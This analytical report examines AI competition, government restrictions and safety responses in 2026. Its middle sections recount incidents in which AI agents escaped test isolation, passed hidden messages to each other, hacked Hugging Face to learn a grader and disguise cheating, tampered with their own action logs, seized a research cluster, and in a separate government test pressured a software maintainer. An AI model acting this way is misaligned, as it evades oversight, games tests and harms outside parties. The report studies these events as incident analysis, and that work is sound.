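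Sam Altman dismissed Anthropic's presentation of Mythos Preview as fear-based marketing, but OpenAI soon released its own security models in a similar way, to vetted users first. Rivals seem to have adopted restricted release at least as readily as the goal of matching the model. OpenAI had begun taking this approach in February, however, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause.

Chinese developers could read Mythos Preview's published scores, but they could not try the model or distil it because Anthropic gave it only to chosen partners. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report on Fable 5, but this is not evidence that Moonshot had reacted to Mythos, because Anthropic found that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit in that report. Any Chinese decision in April to put more chips into hacking research would probably not have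 produced a visible model by June.

### The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Judging by Anthropic's account of its meetings with officials, the American government began working on a response about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. The result was an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary testing of advanced models and ruled out compulsory licences, but ten days later the government imposed a licence on one company.

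Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. An official told Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that another company's claim to have bypassed the safeguards had alarmed the administration, which unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. But Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday without details of the security concern, and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Both accounts could be true, since the two sides evidently disagreed about whether there was anything serious to fix.

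The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department often sends such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers. A letter covering every foreigner, including those living in the United States, had no precedent.

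According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department based its order on a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm thought both uses were new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software over the internet was not an export if the customer never received the software itself. Congress was also considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

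Two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed and said publicly that this should not become the normal way to release a model.

| | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
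| Before the restriction | Trusted partners had it from 9 June | The public had it from 9 June | OpenAI had not launched it |
| What the government did | Required a licence for access by any foreign national, 12 June | The same | Asked OpenAI to start with approved partners, late June |
| Legal force | Binding, with penalties | Binding, with penalties | None |
| First relaxation | 26 June, for listed organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff | None before the end | None before the end |
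| End | Controls lifted 30 June, though wider partner access still depended on talks with officials | Controls lifted 30 June, public access from 1 July | Public release on 9 July |
| Effect on internal use | Barred Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks | Barred Anthropic's foreign staff for 18 days | The request covered only release |

The restrictions hardly affected development. American staff at Anthropic could keep using the models, and the order did not stop the company from training new ones. At most, the controls may have delayed some internal use, as *Beware delaying public deployment* notes. Under the limits, OpenAI's public launch came thirteen days after its restricted preview. Oddly, the letter of 26 June, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5 but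 not from those on Fable 5. For four days, they could therefore use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

The government gained some time and information. An official told Axios on 12 June that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless programming requests. The company promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Competitors were thus cooperating on a precaution after one of them had reported a safety failure.

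Accounts differed on whether anyone had restricted GPT-5.6. A source told Axios for another *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release after government tests and meetings. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. But the administration had just shown with Fable 5 what it could do to a company that refused a request, and OpenAI was presumably aware of this. When Axios covered the launch in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), it described the administration as rethinking its hands-off approach.

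A company that wanted to avoid this kind of government response could have kept its new model internal. The government acted on models that outsiders could attack and report on, and Anthropic could have used Fable 5 internally for months without giving Amazon's researchers anything to report. If officials often respond this way, developers will be better off being secretive than open. The Commerce Department also did not publish its letters, so other developers had to guess what had triggered the order and what would satisfy the government. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary described the two weeks of talks as ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which would have given those developers little guidance.

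The shutdown also affected allied countries, whose companies lost a tool overnight because of a decision in Washington. According to the newsletter The State of AI, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode before a G7 meeting as a warning about relying on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty". These were only statements, and European officials had been making the same argument for years. But if governments fund their own AI in response, a measure meant to keep a dangerous capability away from foreigners will have given some of them a reason to build it themselves.

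### Navier–Stokes: a race without a release

In September 2026, OpenAI redirected a large amount of computing power because of a rumour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar reward. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how the company solved it.

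On Tuesday 1 September, OpenAI's researchers heard that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and its results in mathematics were already far better than earlier models'. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open prize problems and a few others. Nearly 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes. The successful group, which had around 10,000 agents running at once, finished a proof that the flow can break down on 5 September, about 88 hours after the start.

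The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Scientific American reports that on 15 August the two had used Anthropic's models to prove a breakdown in the Euler equations, a major result but not one of the prize problems. They were still trying to make the proof readable to other mathematicians. OpenAI believed the two had solved Navier–Stokes until it contacted them to propose a joint announcement.

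This response passes the first test better than any product launch, because OpenAI says it started the work on the day of the rumour and names the rumour as a reason. The admission is more believable because it was awkward to make during the argument over credit that Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes. But OpenAI gives the new model's abilities as a second reason, and might well have tried the model on famous problems that month anyway.

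The second test is harder to pass, because OpenAI was using a model that it was already training, and its account does not suggest that it brought any training forward. It was racing to get a result rather than to build a more capable system. Still, the episode shows that companies can react to each other before anything becomes public. An exaggerated rumour led OpenAI to set thousands of agents to work, apparently on the same day, although nobody had released a model or published a paper. If Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced on 15 August exactly what they had proved, OpenAI would have known that Navier–Stokes was still open, which could have made it either more or less hurried.

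### What public access gives rivals

A competitor can learn what to try from a rumour, but a public model also gives it something to copy from. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek's researchers later told reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They said they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which would have contained AI-written text.

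Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. OpenAI had an interest in attributing DeepSeek's progress to copying, and DeepSeek in stressing its own skill.

The remaining gap is hard to measure. Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months for V3 compared it with American models that were already public. If a developer's internal model is two or three months ahead of its public one, its lead is longer than such an estimate suggests, unless its rival also has unreleased models. Benchmarks can also overstate the ability of a distilled model, which may be better at imitating good answers to familiar questions than at handling new ones.

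If China's progress depends heavily on distillation, Chinese models should be furthest behind in hacking, the ability that American companies have filtered and restricted most. A rival cannot easily copy answers that Fable 5 refuses to give. A longer lag in hacking alone would not prove that distillation is the cause, because Chinese companies might have put less effort into hacking or published less about it. Researchers could test this by tracking several abilities over the next year, some that American developers restrict and some that they don't. If copying is the main reason for China's progress, the lag should grow for the restricted abilities and stay short for the rest.

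A short lag between the leading models and open-weight ones limits what a leader can do with its advantage. Suppose that open-weight models trail by three months. If Anthropic released a model and then paused for half a year to work on safety, it could expect an open-weight model of similar strength about halfway through the pause. Restricting the release might give it more time, but only against rivals that depend on copying. Google and OpenAI can train models of this strength themselves, so the restriction would do little to slow them.

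### What before-and-after comparisons can establish

Dates are much better at ruling out a link between two launches than at showing that one caused the other. They show that Stargate was not a reply to R1, and that GPT-5.5 did not begin as a reply to Mythos Preview. But launches can fall close together by chance. If two rivals each announced something notable every six weeks, ignoring everyone else, there would be a 56 per cent chance of at least one announcement in the fortnight after any given launch. With four such rivals, the chance would be 80 per cent. OpenAI alone made at least four announcements about new models between mid-April and the end of June 2026, so it was close to inevitable that something would look like a quick reply to Mythos Preview.

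Knowing a company's earlier plans makes it much easier to tell whether an event changed them. We know that o3-mini was on schedule because OpenAI had said in December when to expect it, and that Google changed course because reporters obtained details of how Dean had explained its earlier caution to staff. Such evidence is scarce and uneven, because companies like to announce new safeguards and programmes for defenders but have good reason to keep quiet about moving a training run forward or taking researchers off safety work. The public record after Mythos Preview includes many defensive measures, but it would probably look much the same if OpenAI had also doubled the computing power for its next model that week.

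The choice of cases also exaggerates how much visibility matters. ChatGPT and R1 are famous because people reacted to them. Dozens of other capable models released between 2022 and 2026 prompted no emergency meetings, and any estimate of how often a release prompts rivals to try to catch up would have to include them. Slow effects are even harder to trace. Google's merger came nearly five months after ChatGPT, and by the time a company has built a data centre in response to a rival, many other events could explain it.

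Comparing companies that a launch threatened with companies it did not would be more informative than looking at one company before and after. For example, R1 put more pressure on firms that sold cheap access to models than on firms that sold chips to governments, so a real effect should be larger among the firms selling access. The comparison with earlier plans that Ding recommends would be better still. An evaluator inside a company could record its planned training dates and its division of computing power each month, then check which of them changed after a rival's announcement. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra and reported where the computing power went, which shows that at least one company can produce such figures within weeks when it wants to.

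## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 and what its disclosure changed

OpenAI published those figures while under pressure to explain itself. In July, AI agents it was testing had broken into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had never released the main model involved and was running the tests on its own systems, so the episode might easily have stayed private. Instead, it led to months of investigations and promises, which makes it the best case so far for checking whether a visible danger slows a race.

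### How the intrusion became public

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an unusually automated attacker had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew the source. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to strange activity on their own network, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face's announcement. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on public sale twelve days earlier, and a more capable unreleased model.

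OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures how well they can attack software. It had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure the limits of what they could do, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet. The models got around the isolation and searched other companies' systems for material that would help them cheat on the test. Nobody had told them to do this. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

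Elmore had imagined an AI disaster whose cause stayed in dispute until most people lost interest. In the Hugging Face case, the public learned the cause within five days of the first report. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect the attack, stop it and analyse the traces with its own AI tools. A hospital might not have noticed the attack, or might have blamed ordinary criminals.

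OpenAI came forward even though the harm was well below the level at which state laws require a report. But Hugging Face had already gone public and might have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway, so the episode is weak evidence of what a company does when nobody outside has noticed an incident.

Rivals also learned from the announcement that OpenAI had a model more capable than Sol. A week later, OpenAI added that this was a research prototype that it had never planned to release and had since locked away. In Ding's model, a hint like this can prompt a rival to speed up. Anthropic's visible response was to disclose three incidents of its own before the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic found after OpenAI's disclosure that its models had also broken into real systems during tests. OpenAI's admission probably prompted Anthropic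 to check its records, or at least made it easier for Anthropic to speak up.

### What had stayed out of sight

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first problems to May, two months before the intrusion. During training that month, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving messages for each other, and some of them reached the internet. The table combines OpenAI's dates with those from *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

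| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Apparently nobody |
| Late May | Staff see an agent using the messages and some agents reaching the internet | One team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | Staff following up an automated alert find related activity | Another team at OpenAI |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, repairs the system and later resumes testing | OpenAI's security staff, who miss the wider significance |
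| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which does not know the source |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, which does not know the source either |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own tests | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | Everyone |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the public announcement. The staff who led the response on 5 July did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May, so a wish for secrecy explains little of the delay. The operators at Chernobyl had likewise heard too little about earlier problems with similar reactors. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must raise concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop a run.

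An OpenAI employee told Booth that from outside the incident felt like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Some of them were already public. A day before naming its models, OpenAI had described shutting down another internal model that had got out of its test environment. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access during internal use, which a researcher discovered when the model emailed them. Neither episode had a victim outside the company, and both drew far less reaction than the Hugging Face intrusion.

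In this case, a serious failure did have milder precursors, and the first known sighting came more than six weeks before the intrusion. That supports OpenAI's belief that developers can learn from each stage before the next. But only people inside the company could see these signs, and those who saw them did not stop the tests.

### What the August reports changed

Fuller accounts came slowly. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that such calls were growing. A few days later, OpenAI added that its agents had also got into four accounts on other online services. In a conference talk on 5 August, it first described the messages the agents had sent each other. On 26 August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own.

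These reports corrected OpenAI's public explanation in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explains that the agents already had a way to work out the answers. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the marking worked so they could disguise their cheating. The marking system did not check how they had reached their answers, so the effort gained them nothing.

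The number of agents was also a surprise. METR (2026) and Redwood found that about 1,200 had used the messages, and around 700 of these took part in the attack. Nearly all of them ran on the unreleased model. Some refused to join, but none alerted a human. Others tried to alter the records of their actions, mostly without success. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thought the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Other experts may disagree, but the facts released in July were not enough for anyone to reach that judgement.

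The reports also support the argument that engineers learn things from accidents that they could not learn from theory. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from this group. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible, and that training had rewarded some of the ways they cheated. It is now training models to stop safely or ask for help. OpenAI already had a monitoring system but was not using it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion.

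Yudkowsky and Soares had complained that developers retrain a misbehaving model without finding out what went wrong. OpenAI did look for causes this time, though it found them in the training and the test rather than in the model's inner workings.

The outside investigation had serious limits. Three researchers had six days to study more than a thousand long transcripts and over a million message entries. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material. Sol had taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not give them access to the unreleased model and limited them to events up to 13 July. Between then and 19 July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the public has only the company's brief account of what they did there. These later events may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face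 to anyone worried about AI escaping human control.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that the company chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The first explanation of an incident can be wrong even when the company is trying to be open, so a rival or regulator that acts on that explanation may be responding to something that did not happen.

### A British government test

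The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July, after giving Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the live internet. The institute explained in October 2026, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm.

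The outline was public by 1 September, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentioned it, but the full analysis took until October. The institute used some of that time to replay the scenario, and found that the model attacked just as often when told the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

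The institute had no product to sell, so commercial secrecy cannot be the only reason such reports are slow. Investigators need time to establish the facts, and a public body can also be embarrassed. The delay was still a problem because Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to trusted partners in June, whereas OpenAI's main model was a prototype for internal use. The partners would presumably have wanted the details before October, even though the institute ran its test with the model's hacking safeguards switched off, which may have made the behaviour more likely.

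### Which responses the incident caused

OpenAI's first restrictions are the easiest to attribute to the intrusion. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped using its best models in research clusters for work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. It did not conclude that Astra might have critical hacking abilities until 7 August, more than two weeks later, so that conclusion cannot have been the reason for the restrictions.

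Later measures are harder to attribute to the intrusion. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited both the intrusion and the abilities of its Astra model as reasons, but Astra had played no part in the attack, and OpenAI's rules would have required extra safeguards for it even without the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

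*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI named its models. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The first 1,134 signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the total had reached nearly 1,400 by the end of August. As Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the statement asks for the means to slow down later and does not ask anyone to slow down now. A CNN report, published by ABC7 as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), described it instead as a plea to slow down.

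*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) does not mention Hugging Face, and the intrusion more likely brought the statement attention and signatures than inspired it. Its stated worry is that AI will automate AI research and that progress will then outrun human control. The text is dated only July 2026, so the organisers could have drafted it before the disclosure, and seven days would have been a short time to collect more than 1,100 signatures across rival companies. In early June, Anthropic had also supported a pause, provided that several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions, as Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman did connect the intrusion to the statement. In an interview on the day the statement appeared, he said the escaped models raised long-term questions and that developers might have to pace their work.

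Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), is better evidence of a change of mind. He gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has drastically sped up AI research since the summer, and the other is the Hugging Face intrusion. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time, but that researchers could learn a great deal from current models.

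The essay proposes three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed itself to the first of these without waiting for others.

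The dates suggest that the detailed reports affected Amodei more than the first announcement did. On 14 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI named its models, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its safeguards. The METR and Redwood report came out on 26 August, and Amodei cites it in his essay. But he also had months of evidence about automated research, which may have persuaded him on its own.

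The departures of safety staff are harder to link to the intrusion. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) listed four senior people who had recently left OpenAI, including the head of safety systems, but did not attribute their departures to the intrusion. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, and David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports, so he might well have left without the intrusion. Still, the head of one AI safety group told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. If that is right, an incident can restrain a company through its employees, who are hard to replace and can easily find work at a rival.

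On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the accord called for steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

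The accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but Washington had been moving in this direction since its executive order of 2 June. By late September, officials had also dealt with Mythos Preview, the dispute over Fable 5 and the launch of Astra. The intrusion probably helped bring about the accord, though it is impossible to say how much.

The European Commission's inquiries are much easier to trace, because they concern the incidents themselves. By mid-October, according to The Next Web, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed what happened. A developer that has kept a similar incident secret may conclude that silence is safer, particularly if no outside victim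 is likely to notice.

### Whether anyone slowed down

At least two leading developers say they slowed part of their work. OpenAI paused some training, and it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. After its own incidents, Anthropic paused some hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

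But Anthropic did not describe these pauses until 1 September, after most of the training had resumed. Until then, it had said publicly that it did not need to pause. So when OpenAI announced its own pause, it could not have known from public statements that its closest rival had also paused some work. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models with a detection lag, both companies held back somewhat, though neither could count on the other to do the same.

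The largest delay became public on 30 November, when Amodei revealed that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted more time to protect its model's trained parameters from theft and to improve alignment. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes TechCrunch, says the run was rescheduled from November to January and that more than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work.

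Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay could halve its lead. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and expects to make up some of the time. Only Anthropic knows when the run would otherwise have started, although evaluators with employee-level access might be able to check.

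Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. The wait is an experiment that Anthropic can end at any time, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's plan is the first commitment in the episode that directly restricts internal use for AI research. *Beware delaying public deployment* considered such restrictions more important than restrictions on release.

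Meanwhile, the launches continued, as the table shows.

| Month in 2026 | Steps towards caution | Signs of continued racing |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI restricts research runs after the intrusion | GPT-5.6 goes on public sale, before the intrusion |
| August | OpenAI announces its two-week pause | OpenAI's agents contribute 3.1 working days for each day of human labour |
| September | Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators, and companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic, Google and Meta announce updates in the same week |
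| October | Anthropic announces that METR staff have started work as embedded evaluators | Meta introduces Muse Wonder |
| November | Anthropic reveals its training delay and 14-day wait | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing its pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run, which used more than 100,000 chips. Semafor saw the launch as an attempt to regain the initiative, and in the same report described the first bill in Congress to pause AI development as largely symbolic.

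OpenAI's launches came at about the same rate as before. It released GPT-5.5 in late April, previewed GPT-5.6 in late June, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. The gaps were roughly nine, ten and ten weeks. This is weak evidence either way, since OpenAI had probably trained much of Astra before July, and a delay to training in August might not affect launches until 2027. Anthropic's postponed run might not affect its launches until then either.

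OpenAI did not relax its targets for automating research either. In September, it said it had met its goal of an automated "research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, it estimated that its agents had completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23 per cent in March. Amodei and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had named this kind of automation as their main reason for wanting to slow down.

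Spending kept growing too. Xinhua reported that Nvidia's quarterly revenue, announced on 17 November, had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. Two days later, Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Companies had ordered many of Nvidia's chips long before July, so its revenue is weak evidence of how they responded to the intrusion. Anthropic's decision to go public is better evidence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincerely worried but observes that he was not worried enough to delay the offering.

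Karpf also doubts that voluntary evaluators can restrain anyone. Bank supervisors have power because the government places them in banks. Evaluators who work at a company's invitation, for far less pay than its staff, may hope for a job there or be outmatched. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. But Anthropic could answer much of this objection by giving up control over what evaluators publish, and an evaluator can tell rivals that a training run has stopped without having the power to stop it.

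A more basic criticism is of Anthropic's belief that by leading the race it can pull other companies towards safer practices. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's lead makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that even Anthropic's own practices are inadequate.

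The response was unusually fast compared with responses to earlier technologies. Even the Chernobyl conventions took five months. Within three months of the Hugging Face disclosure, companies had signed the White House accord and outside evaluators were working inside Anthropic. Two rivals had paused some training, and their leaders were asking for limits on their own industry, something hardly anyone in the industry had done when ChatGPT came out.

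However, the accord is voluntary, and its first deadlines had not yet passed in early December. Those deadlines cover teams, audits and controls rather than limits on training. No leading developer is known to have reduced its total computing power for frontier research, and OpenAI's limits on Astra mostly shifted work to other models.

OpenAI has improved its precautions and now monitors far more of its training and testing than it did in June. But when it launched Astra, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones in tests of whether models could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

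## What the United States and China did as AI dangers became visible

The pauses and promises that followed the Hugging Face intrusion came almost entirely from American companies. When Amodei called in September for an agreement with authoritarian governments as well, the United States and China were already preparing to talk. Their leaders discussed AI at three summits in 2026, and the two governments agreed to warn each other about serious incidents. They did not agree to limit AI development, and they kept competing.

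### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI, but he gave no date or agenda (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). According to Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Washington presented the summit as a set of deals, while Beijing presented it as a new doctrine for the relationship.

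The United States made the first specific proposal on 20 September, when its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US suggested each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Bessent wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal.

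China accepted within a week, when Xi visited the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are almost identical. Both describe a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with an exchange due by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The most obvious difference is that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. But the leaders were further apart. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Xi wanted AI kept under human control, while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

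Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that AI should not take major military action without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The Xinhua article does not mention a military agreement, the incident channel or the exchange due that month.

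The military agreement would go further than the 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it would work. A human who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is nominally involved in the decision but has little time to assess the targets.

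### What the incident channel covers

The channel is for serious incidents involving either country's own models. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent promised prompt notices about these incidents, but he gave no starting date and did not explain how the governments would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. It is unclear whether the channel is working yet or whether anyone has used it.

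Neither side appears to have a duty to report anything, either. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel and the dialogue as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental escalation. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain AI development and have no means of verification or enforcement.

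A channel like this could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of escaped American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and a quick warning from Washington could stop it from retaliating. In Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks the two countries don't have to trust each other first, as long as they accept that they are both vulnerable.

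But earlier direct lines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests another difficulty. OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until about a week after they broke in, so the American government could not have warned anyone sooner. A government can pass on only what companies tell it, but Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposal gave the private sector no role.

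Governments may also hesitate to send a warning because of what it reveals. In Ding's model of safety warnings, the confidential channel reduces risk because the rival cannot see it. But a warning between Washington and Beijing goes directly to the rival, and presumably not to the public. A government that warns the other side that an AI model has escaped and attacked a foreign network also discloses that such a model exists. It risks prompting the rival to pursue a similar model, without gaining any public pressure for restraint. This matters less when the incident has already crossed a border, because the other country will probably find out anyway.

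### Whether visible dangers led to the talks

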